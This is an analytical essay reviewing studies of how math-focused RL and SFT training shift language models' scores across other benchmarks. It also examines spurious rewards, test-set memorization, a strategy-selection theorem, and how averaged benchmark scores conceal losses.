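Qwen's answers show two kinds of loss. One ToolUse prompt asks for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen wrote a single correct tool call. After training, it wrote the same call, then asked for the tool's output, simulated more of the exchange and repeated the call, so the scoring program marked the answer wrong. This looks like a change in habits, and a program that scored only the first call would have marked the answer correct. In one HaluEval item, Qwen had to check the false answer that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, which appeared in the 1840s. Qwen used the required format both times, but it rejected the answer before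 training and accepted it afterwards, which is an error of judgment.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data raised its mean gain from 5.3 to 9.0 points. Most of the extra gain came from math, planning, CoQA and MC-TACO, and the losses on the safety tests shrank by about 4 points each. But ToolUse fell further, to 20.6, and IFEval to 56.7, so the run without the programming problems is the better choice for someone who needs a model to follow instructions or call tools, despite its lower mean.

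The models also responded differently to SFT on the same 40,000 worked solutions. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 benchmarks outside math, and Gemma on all 14. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited Qwen better because a larger Qwen model had written them. This is plausible, but Gemma also started with higher scores on some tests, so it could fall further. On CoQA, Qwen fell from 11.8 to 1.6 and Gemma from 52.3 to 1.6. Both models scored exactly 0.0 on HaluEval and Science after SFT, which suggests that the scoring program could not read their answers.

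The usual score can also hide a difference between models. BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model moves colored boxes to their targets. RL raised the share of attempts that Qwen got right from 3.8% to 9.9%, and lowered Gemma's from 9.1% to 7.3%. Yet after RL, Gemma solved 30 of the 100 puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 16. It gained 1,011 correct answers on the 14 puzzles it had never solved before and lost 2,819 on the 16 it could already solve.

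This experiment does not show that the model family causes these differences. Gemma was already instruction-tuned before this training and Qwen was not, and the models differ in size. Cheng and colleagues also report only one run per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

### Code training on six models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, avoided the first of these problems by using only models that developers had already tuned for instructions or chat. They trained six such models by SFT on Python problems with tested solutions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run had 1,706 examples and 107 training steps, and the scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

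They sorted the examples into ten categories by how the solution works, such as dynamic programming, sorting or string parsing. They trained each model on each category separately, and once on a balanced mix of all ten. The eleven benchmarks were three code tests, three math tests and five question-answering tests on science, finance, law and medical calculations. These are the changes in points after training on the balanced mix:

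| Model | Question answering | Code and math | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.9 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +2.2 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

Training on code improved question answering in every model but improved the combined score for code and math in only two. Qwen3 gained 1.4 points in math but lost 6.5 in code, although this training used only code. Gemma-2 gained 0.5 points in code but lost 3.0 in math. The overall means for Qwen3 and Gemma-2 changed by only 0.3 points.

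The 60 runs on single categories show the same pattern. All of them raised the mean for question answering and 44 raised the overall mean, but only 24 raised the mean for code and math. On Qwen3, seven of the ten categories raised the overall mean and none raised the mean for code and math. The gains in question answering also depend partly on the choice of tests. When Yu and colleagues left out the two science tests in a check on one seed, the mean of the other three rose in only 45 of the 60 runs.

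The best category depended on the model as well. Training on general utility code raised Llama-3.1's score on medium-difficulty MATH problems by 7.6 points and lowered Llama-3.2's by 1.9. Training on dynamic programming lowered Llama-3.1's score by 2.9 points and raised Llama-3.2's by 1.9. But the test has only 105 problems, so a change of 1.9 points is two problems. Yu and colleagues did no significance tests.

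A larger experiment, in which each model was trained on all 35,974 examples, provides better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1 gained 6.0 points and Llama-3.2 lost 23.1. Both models come from the same developer and the same generation, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict how training will affect it.

Some of the math gains come from a limit on answer length. The main GSM8K test cut answers off at 256 tokens, which is too short for some solutions. When Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024, the untrained Qwen3's score rose from 76.6 to 93.0. They tested five larger training sets on each model with both limits. All five raised Qwen3's score by 9 to 13 points with the short limit, but only one raised it with the long limit, by 0.3 points. The two Llama results held up, at +3.6 and −22.4. They did not repeat the check on the smaller runs,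 but Qwen3's 1.4-point gain in math may well have the same cause.

Qwen3's loss in code is more convincing. Yu and colleagues examined one seed item by item. Across the ten categories, they found 154 cases where Qwen3 failed a HumanEval problem it had solved before training, and 36 where it solved one it had failed. In 131 of the 154, the new program ran but gave a wrong result on a test. One problem requires a function that removes every number occurring more than once in a list. Before training, Qwen3 did this correctly, but after training on any of the categories it kept one copy of each repeated number. For Gemma-2, 27 of the 85 losses came from how the scoring program handled indentation, so its true gain in code may be larger than reported.

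### What a model learned in pretraining

Models differ most in their pretraining data, and the best evidence that this matters comes from experiments with useless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models by RL on the same math problems with progressively worse rewards. One version rewarded correct answers, another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong one, and another gave a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss.

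Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 on MATH500. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. Rewards for wrong answers also helped the general Qwen2.5 models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from wrong-answer or random rewards, and some got worse. A higher MATH500 score after reinforcement learning on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

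Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program as part of its solution and then predicts the program's output because it can't run the code. They measured how often each model did this on MATH500 before training and how accurate the answers were. They also tested the effect of making each answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

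| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8 | −21.6 |

The paper's table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 35.0, but its text gives 28.0. Only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.

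RL raised the scores of both Qwen models, but it made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often and Qwen2.5-7B use it less. After training with useless rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 90% of its answers, and 58% of its average gain came from problems where it had switched from words to code. Qwen2.5-7B is bad at code reasoning, and 94% of its gain came from problems where it had switched from code to words.

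The forced-Python test supports a causal link, because only the start of the answer changed. In another test, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward whenever an answer contained the word "python". Rewarding answers only for their format then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH500 score as much as before, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have reduced repetition in the answers.

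Random rewards favor no answer on average, so it is strange that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to do. If that tendency helps, as code reasoning does for Qwen2.5-Math, the score rises. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores in runs with different seeds rose or fell by chance.

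Others dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model's choices less varied, and that this doesn't replace the information in a real reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some strong models outside the Qwen family. The review calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

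A simpler objection is that the first prompt may have suited the model badly and lowered its starting score, which would account for some of the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text raised its score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding those examples requires no training.

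*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the base model itself matters. Normally, two models in RL write different answers and so train on different data. In this experiment, two starting models trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one still changed more than the other.

### Memorized test problems

Qwen may also have seen the test problems and their answers during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. A model is unlikely to guess the exact wording of so many problems it hasn't seen.

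The gains from useless rewards also shrink on newer tests. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the weak and useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its own training problems are not in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't show that the test problems were new to Qwen.

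Qwen got half of the problems wrong before training, which needs explaining if it had memorized the answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that RL with useless rewards makes the model retrieve answers it had stored but did not reliably use. They found signs of memorized problems in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, and none in the Llama and OLMo models they tested. As Qwen2.5-Math was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the probability it assigned to the correct MATH500 answers rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of problem and answer fell. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

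They then looked for the stored answers inside the network. Restoring the original weights in three middle layers lowered the trained model's accuracy on a set of apparently memorized MATH500 problems from 98% to 86%. The same change had no effect on its accuracy on LiveMathBench, a newer test that they treat as free of leaked problems.

In their most practical test, Yan and colleagues used a detector to flag prompts that seemed to trigger memory, then weakened the neurons involved. They applied this method to 128 MATH500 problems that the model had failed before RL and solved afterwards. The detector flagged 79 of them, and the model failed 19 of those once the neurons were weakened. At least 19 of the 128 new successes (15%) therefore depended on those neurons, but most of the gain could still have other causes. The detector flagged nothing on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues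 point out that scores on those tests did not change, but the method could not have changed them, because it only affects flagged prompts.

LiveMathBench scores also rose a little after training with wrong or random rewards, and the model improved on the same problems as it did with correct rewards. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to lay out its answers better. Memorized answers and better layout can both contribute to the same gain.

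Memorization could help explain why Qwen gained 11.9 points on MATH500 and Gemma only 2.0 in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. It can't easily explain why Qwen's tool use and refusals got worse. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so the studies of useless rewards show only that some of Qwen's math gain might have appeared without that reward. Training Qwen and Gemma with random rewards and running the same 18 benchmarks would show how much.

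### A theorem about strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Math training makes the strategies that solve math problems more common, which helps on another task only if those strategies work there too. They prove this for a simplified model.

In the simplified model, an answer has two stages. The model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to write the answer. The chance of picking a strategy depends on features of the problem, which are numbers that describe it. Training can change the weight a strategy gives to each feature but not the features themselves. The overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ measures how similar their features are:

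c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of features of problem x, and the angle brackets are the dot product, which multiplies matching features and adds up the results. Each strategy z gets support from every training problem it can solve, in proportion to the overlap:

support(z) = Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) · [z works on xᵢ]

The square brackets equal 1 if the strategy works and 0 if it doesn't. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support, and call a strategy valid if it works on the new problem. The theorem gives the chance that the model picks a valid strategy after training:

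P_after(valid) = P_before(valid and in S) / P_before(in S)

In other words, training removes every strategy outside S and leaves the proportions among the remaining ones as they were.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The features of different training problems must be orthogonal, with no overlap, although Cheng and colleagues say that linear independence is enough. The answer stage must be able to fit all the training problems. Training must run to its end in infinitely small steps, with a tiny but nonzero penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, training would keep only the working strategies that were most likely at the start. Turning the chance of picking a valid strategy into a score also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new problem.

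An invented example shows how the same training can help one model and harm another. It has four strategies, one training problem and one new problem. Algebra and listing every case solve the training problem, so S contains these two. Listing every case and trial and error solve the new problem. The two problems have a positive overlap because listing every case solves both.

| Strategy | Solves training problem | Solves new problem | Model A | Model B |
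|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | yes | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Listing every case | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trial and error | no | yes | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Immediate guess | no | no | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance of success before | | | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of success after | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before training, model A solves the new problem with probability 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and model B with probability 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Training leaves only two strategies, algebra and listing cases. Model A used listing three times as often as algebra, so its chance of solving the new problem rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Model B used algebra three times as often as listing, so its chance falls to 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Both models would get better at the training problem. If trial and error were the only strategy that solved the new problem, both models' chances of solving it would drop to zero.

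Training that stops early has a partial effect. If a strategy has become twice as likely on the training problem and the overlap is 0.5, its weight on the new problem is multiplied by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for SFT, in which a model can keep only the strategies that the worked answers demonstrate. In the example, a worked answer that used algebra would reduce both models' use of listing cases to zero, even though listing cases also solves the training problem. This gives a reason why SFT can harm other skills more than RL does.

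One experiment tested whether RL changes Qwen's strategies. Qwen answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after, and another language model sorted the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which is consistent with the theorem. On one LiveCodeBench problem, Qwen used three methods before training, but all 16 answers used the same method afterwards.

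However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the untrained model's 16 answers. These methods may not be new, since a method that the untrained model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The larger weakness is that Cheng and colleagues did this only for Qwen. To explain why Gemma moved the other way on planning or tool use, they would have to show that it started with different strategies or overlaps, and they measured neither. Without those measurements, the theorem can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. The theorem also leaves out clipping, so random rewards would do nothing in its simplified model. Shao and colleagues' measurements of code reasoning are the closest thing to a direct test. Before training, they recorded how often each model used a strategy and how well it worked. With correct rewards,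 both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT then moved away from the code reasoning that had worked poorly for them.

### The same model and data with different results

Two research groups trained the same base model and got different results, so the base model can't explain every disagreement. Both groups trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on math problems from a collection that Huan and colleagues had built. Huan's run lasted 140 steps and Cheng's lasted 200. Scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose in Huan and colleagues' earlier study and fell in Cheng and colleagues' study. The table compares the eleven benchmarks that the two studies share.

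| Benchmark | 140-step run | Change | 200-step run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | +27.4 | 75.5 → 87.4 | +11.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | +42.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | +18.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 → 38.0 | +28.7 | 14.0 → 25.2 | +11.2 |
| GPQA | 42.6 → 57.7 | +15.1 | 42.4 → 47.3 | +4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | +10.9 | 29.4 → 35.3 | +5.9 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | +54.7 | 54.3 → 66.1 | +11.8 |
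| HEAD-QA | 37.6 → 40.2 | +2.6 | 36.1 → 37.0 | +0.9 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | +18.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | +41.8 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | +6.3 | 50.0 → 63.5 | +13.5 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | +0.8 | 66.2 → 59.6 | −6.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | +5.0 | 35.8 → 29.1 | −6.7 |

The two studies used nearly the same training settings, including the same learning rate, 512 problems per step, 16 answers per problem and answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. The lower clipping limit was 0.22 in one study and 0.20 in the other. Huan and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Cheng and colleagues don't list one.

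On MATH500 and ACPBench, the two groups' trained models scored within a point of each other, but their scores for the untrained model differ by 15 and 44 points. The untrained weights were identical, so the gap must come from how the groups ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues used the model's own chat template. Huan and colleagues name two evaluation programs but give no template, and they used only the multiple-choice part of ACPBench. Much of the 54.7-point gain on ACPBench could therefore come from better answer formatting.

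On IFEval and HaluEval, by contrast, the gaps grew after training. The starting scores on HaluEval are almost equal, at 35.7 and 35.8, and on IFEval they are 3 points apart. After training, the gaps are 11.6 and 10.4 points. Both groups scored IFEval in the same way, with one answer per prompt. A difference in scoring could still matter if it affected only the trained model, for instance if that model had begun to write longer answers, but there is no sign of this in the starting scores.

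The 60 extra training steps in Cheng's run don't account for the difference between the two models. Longer training could have done more damage to other skills, but Cheng's run also learned less of the hardest math, scoring 33.1 on AIME 2024 compared with 55.7. Based on a curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their model's progress, it would need about 18 times as many steps to reach 55.7, though this is only a rough estimate because it goes far beyond the range they tested. Nearly the same training seems to have produced two quite different models.

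SFT led to a similar contradiction on MC-TACO, where Huan's model lost 29.5 points and Cheng's gained 16.7. Neither group repeated its training with other random seeds, so nobody knows how much two runs of the same recipe differ. Each group could score both trained models with its own tests. If the results agreed, the contradiction would come from the scoring; otherwise, it would come from the training.

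The choice of benchmarks adds to the contrast. Huan and colleagues found no losses after RL, but their suite did not include four of the six benchmarks on which Cheng's Qwen model got worse: DELTA, ToolUse and the two safety tests.

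## How the arithmetic of a mean conceals losses

After math training, Qwen's mean over 18 benchmarks rose by 5.3 points although six of its scores fell. The six losses add up to 37.8 points and the twelve gains to 133.8. The difference is 96.0, and dividing it by 18 gives 5.3. The same sum works for any average with fixed weights. If benchmark i has weight wᵢ, its score changes by Δᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

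change in the average = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₘΔₘ

Each term is one benchmark's contribution to the result. Qwen's 41.8-point gain on CoQA was larger than all six losses combined and contributed 41.8/18 = 2.3 of the 5.3 points.

### One large loss and many small gains

Suppose the score on one of m benchmarks falls by L points. With equal weights, the mean stays level if the other scores rise by L/(m − 1) points on average. In a suite of 18 benchmarks, an average gain of 20/17, or about 1.2 points, on the other 17 cancels a loss of 20 points on one. A loss of 20 points on HumanEval is about 33 of its 164 programs. A gain of 1.2 points on MATH500 is six of its 500 problems, which could easily be noise.

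The more benchmarks a suite has, the less each of the others must gain to cancel a loss on one. To cancel a 20-point loss, the other benchmarks must gain 6.7 points each in a suite of four, 3.3 in a suite of seven and 1.2 in a suite of 18. Readers can learn more from a long suite if the paper reports all the scores, but each score has less effect on the mean.

Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, call the arithmetic mean "fully compensatory" because a surplus on one indicator offsets a shortfall on another at a fixed rate. In the benchmark mean the rate is one to one, however low a score already is, so a fall from 10 to 0 lowers the mean as much as a fall from 70 to 60. In their example, a country that scores 0.5 on two indicators ties with one that scores 1.0 and 0.0. Likewise, a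 model that solves half of all math problems and half of all programming problems would tie with one that solves every math problem and no programming problems.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that averaging favors well-rounded models over those that do very well on one task, even though a particular user may need the specialist. A specialist with low scores elsewhere does rank badly. But a mean doesn't require a model to be good at everything, since a large enough gain on one test offsets a failure on another.

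### Weights that nobody chose

Two of the runs by Li and colleagues show how much the weights matter. They trained one copy of the base model only on CountDown problems and another only on programming tasks. These are the changes in the three domain means:

| Training data | Math (3 tests) | Code (2 tests) | Puzzles (2 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown | +29.90 | −37.87 | +12.19 |
| Code | −3.31 | +6.49 | +13.48 |

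(The puzzle figure for CountDown uses 21.26, the average of the two puzzle scores, instead of the 21.13 that Li and colleagues print.)

The benchmark mean counts each domain as many times as it has tests:

CountDown: (3 × 29.90 − 2 × 37.87 + 2 × 12.19) / 7 = +5.5

Code: (−3 × 3.31 + 2 × 6.49 + 2 × 13.48) / 7 = +4.3

The mean of domain means counts each domain once:

CountDown: (29.90 − 37.87 + 12.19) / 3 = +1.4

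Code: (−3.31 + 6.49 + 13.48) / 3 = +5.6

CountDown training wins on the benchmark mean but clearly loses on the mean of domain means. If code and puzzles share the remaining weight equally, CountDown training wins whenever math has more than 41% of the weight. Math has 43% of the weight in the benchmark mean and 33% in the mean of domain means, so the extra math test decides which run looks better. Both averages rose after CountDown training, which hides a 38-point fall in the code mean.

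Averaging benchmark scores also gives individual problems unequal weight, because benchmarks differ in size. A model that solves one more of AIME's 30 problems can fail five more of HumanEval's 164 without lowering its mean.

Some leaderboards have the same imbalance. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the scoring formula for BabyLM 2026, a competition for models trained on relatively little text. The overall score is (7N + 2H)/9, where N is the mean of seven language tasks and H is the mean of two tests that compare the model with human behavior. A point on N raises the overall score 3.5 times as much as a point on H. Even so, the model with the best N, 53.59, did not come first overall, because it did worse on the human-behavior tests.

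A component with a small weight can decide a ranking if its scores differ enough between models. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, and the three are uncorrelated, publications explain 78% of the variation in the overall rating and the others 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the shares of uncorrelated components must add up to 100%.) Putting all three on the same scale doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each still explains 66% of the variation and publications only 23%. Two coding tests whose scores rise and fall together can outweigh a single logic test in the same way.

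Counting a benchmark more than once can change how models rank, even though the copies add no new information. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected scores that developers had published on 148 benchmarks and listed some of the benchmarks several times. With equal weights, exact copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking.

The problem also occurs within a single benchmark, because its score is an average over items. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that some overstate how broadly competent a model is, because the model does much better on some topics than others. Removing items from overrepresented topics substantially changed the scores on these uneven benchmarks.

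### One test that decides the result

A quick way to find out whether a single test is responsible for a gain is to leave it out. If the mean of m benchmarks changed by Δ, the change without benchmark j is

change without j = (mΔ − Δⱼ) / (m − 1)

Leaving out test j turns a positive mean change negative if that test gained more than mΔ, the total of all the changes. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Gemma's 18 changes add up to 20.8 points, a mean of +1.2. CoQA, a conversational reading test, rose by 26.3 points. Without it, the mean change is (20.8 − 26.3)/17 = −0.3. Leaving out any other single test gives a mean change between +0.7 and +1.7. Qwen's gain is more robust, since its mean rises by at least 3.2 points whichever test is left out.

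CoQA's score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a model can gain points by answering more briefly without understanding the passage any better. Some of Gemma's 26.3 points may have come from shorter answers.

The run in which the model trained on CountDown problems is a more extreme case. The mean of all seven tests rose by 5.5 points, but the mean of the six tests other than CountDown fell by 6.2.

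Li and colleagues noticed a similar problem with Knights-and-Knaves. They argue that average scores rise as training covers more domains, but they exclude the run trained only on puzzles as an outlier because its very high Knights-and-Knaves score inflates its average. The test also raised the averages of the other runs that included puzzle data. Their puzzle mean rose by more than 40 points, compared with 13 to 16 for runs without puzzle data. It would have been a better check to keep the run and drop the test from every average.

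Readers can use the same arithmetic to prove a loss when a paper gives only a mean and its best results. Suppose an abstract reported that Gemma gained an average of 1.2 points over 18 benchmarks, including 26.3 on CoQA and 9.3 on tool use. The total gain would be about 21.6 points, but those two benchmarks alone gained 35.6. The other 16 changes must therefore total about −14, so at least one score fell by about 0.9 points or more.

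### Room to rise

A score of s can rise by at most 100 − s points and fall by at most s. CountDown could dominate the base model's mean because the model started at 1.05 on that test. Training raised that score to 76.61, and the same training raised the instruct version's score from 24.35 to 66.89. CountDown therefore added 10.8 points to the base model's mean and 6.1 to the instruct model's. The average of the other six tests fell by 6.2 points for the base model and rose by 2.9 for the instruct model.

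Qwen's CoQA score rose by 41.8 points and Gemma's by 26.3, but Qwen finished at 53.6, about where Gemma had started. Qwen's low starting score therefore helps it in a comparison of mean gains.

A low score doesn't always rise easily, however. Lin and Lin describe the link between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the test and a how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 1. They use AIME as an example of a test where models can score near zero and MATH-500 as one where they can score near 100%. The following invented example sets a to 1 and raises ability from 0 to 0.5 on three tests:

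| Test | Difficulty b | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 97.7 | 99.4 | +1.7 |
| Medium | 0 | 50.0 | 69.1 | +19.1 |
| Hard | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | +1.7 |

Ability improves equally on all three tests, but the medium test accounts for 85% of the rise in the mean. Tests on which the model has only just begun to succeed therefore have the most influence on later changes in the mean.

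This can hide a serious loss on an easy test. Suppose the easy and medium tests measure separate skills. The model's medium skill rises by half a unit, as in the table, while its easy skill falls by a whole unit from the level that gives 99.4. The easy score drops only to 93.3, so the mean of the two scores rises by 6.5 points. But the model lost twice as much skill as it gained, and it now makes about eleven times as many mistakes on the easy test, which someone who relied on it for easy problems would notice.

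### The choice of tests

The suite itself can decide whether training seems to help. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen by SFT on worked math solutions, its scores on the four math tests rose by 12.2, 48.7, 34.7 and 9.9 points. The average change shrinks as the suite takes in more domains:

| Tests in the average | Number | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | +26.4 |
| Math and coding | 7 | +11.1 |
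| Math, coding, knowledge and planning | 12 | +2.5 |
| All, including general capabilities | 18 | −6.6 |

A suite that covers three of the four domains still shows an improvement, although scores fell by an average of 9.4 points on the coding tests and 9.5 on the knowledge and planning tests. Qwen's score dropped to zero on two tests, probably because of unreadable answers, but the mean change over the other 16 is still negative, at −2.5.

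The math average also counts AIME twice, as AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two sets contain different problems from the same contest, and together they account for 83.4 of the 105.5 points gained in math. If they shared a single weight, the math average would rise by 21.3 points instead of 26.4.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking of training methods. On the four math tests, SFT did best with +26.4, ahead of RL on math and code with +19.0 and RL on math alone with about +12. Over all 18 tests, SFT came last with −6.6, behind the two RL runs with +9.0 and +5.3. A researcher who tested only math would therefore choose SFT, even though it did the most damage on the other tests.

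Dehghani and colleagues found the same sensitivity in SuperGLUE, an older suite of eight language tasks. They ranked about 55 models by mean score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and six different models came first at least once. The choice of tasks can therefore change which model ranks first even when nobody picks them dishonestly.

### Does a mean measure general ability?

The best defense of the mean is that every test is an imperfect measure of the same general ability. Averaging would then reduce the errors of the individual tests, and a fall on one of them would matter little. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call this a reflective model and write each score as

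xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the hidden ability, λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on it, and εᵢ is error. Under this model the tests are interchangeable. The alternative is a formative model, in which the tests together define what the index means. Leaving one out then changes what the index measures.

Comparisons of different models provide good evidence for a general ability. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks represented paid work or tool use, and the mean of the other eleven predicted, on average, 77% of the variation in scores on each of these. A mean therefore works well for roughly ranking very different models. Zhu still recommends reporting the scores separately, because using three factors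 raised the figure to 81%, though this advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods.

These correlations are much weaker evidence about a single training run. Among children aged 5 to 15, running speed and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but a month of sprint training won't improve a child's vocabulary. Model size and release date are the equivalents of age here. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. Zhu's main factor closely tracked release date. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variation that the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no drop. Comparing a model before and after training holds constant its size and nearly everything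 else associated with its release date.

The general-ability model also predicts that if training changes ability η and all the λᵢ are positive, every score should move in the same direction, apart from noise. If some scores rise and others fall by more than noise can explain, the training changed something more specific than general ability. A change in one general ability can't explain why Qwen's scores rose by up to 18.8 points on math tests and fell by about 8 on both safety tests.

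Specialized training may also be weakening the correlations between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared scores on four benchmarks over time. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialized in reasoning arrived. The two groups had only eight and four models, respectively, so this evidence is merely suggestive.

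A mean can be useful even if no general ability underlies the scores. If the weights match how often a user needs each skill, and each test represents its skill well, the weighted mean estimates the share of requests the model will handle correctly. It can then be reasonable to accept losses on rare tasks in exchange for gains on common ones.

People use models very differently. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages involve programming. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that, among less active users, programming makes up 5.1% of conversations on Bing Copilot and 14.5% in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Mathematics and logic make up 2.4% and 1.8%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, programming grew from about 11% of all text processed in early 2025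 to more than 50% late that year, according to *State of AI* (2026). Programming requests are much longer than others, so their share of requests was probably smaller.

None of these groups would choose the weights in Li and colleagues' suite, where math and puzzles together count two and a half times as much as code. If programming is weighted against math and logic as in WildChat, and the math and logic share is split equally between math and puzzles, the CountDown run's gain of 5.5 points becomes a loss of 31. The Bing Copilot shares give a loss of 19. The tests only roughly match what people ask in those chats, but the result is clearly a loss in both cases. Code training would come out ahead with either set of weights.

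Weights based on average use are still wrong for a user who only writes programs. They also count all errors as equally serious. A developer may be willing to give up a point on MATH500 for a point on AIME, but not to give up a point of accuracy in refusing dangerous requests for a point on either benchmark.

### Hidden losses and missing tests

A mean can hide losses only on tests that someone ran. Gemma's mean change of +1.2 doesn't show its 11 losses, but Cheng and colleagues published all 18 scores, so any reader can find them. Researchers who reported only the mean could correct the omission by publishing the scores they already had.

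All four math scores rose in the SFT run, so if Cheng and colleagues had tested only math, even a complete table of results would have shown no loss. Tests that were never run have a weight of zero in every average, and only running them could reveal a loss. The suite used by Huan and colleagues has the same gap because it lacked the two safety tests.

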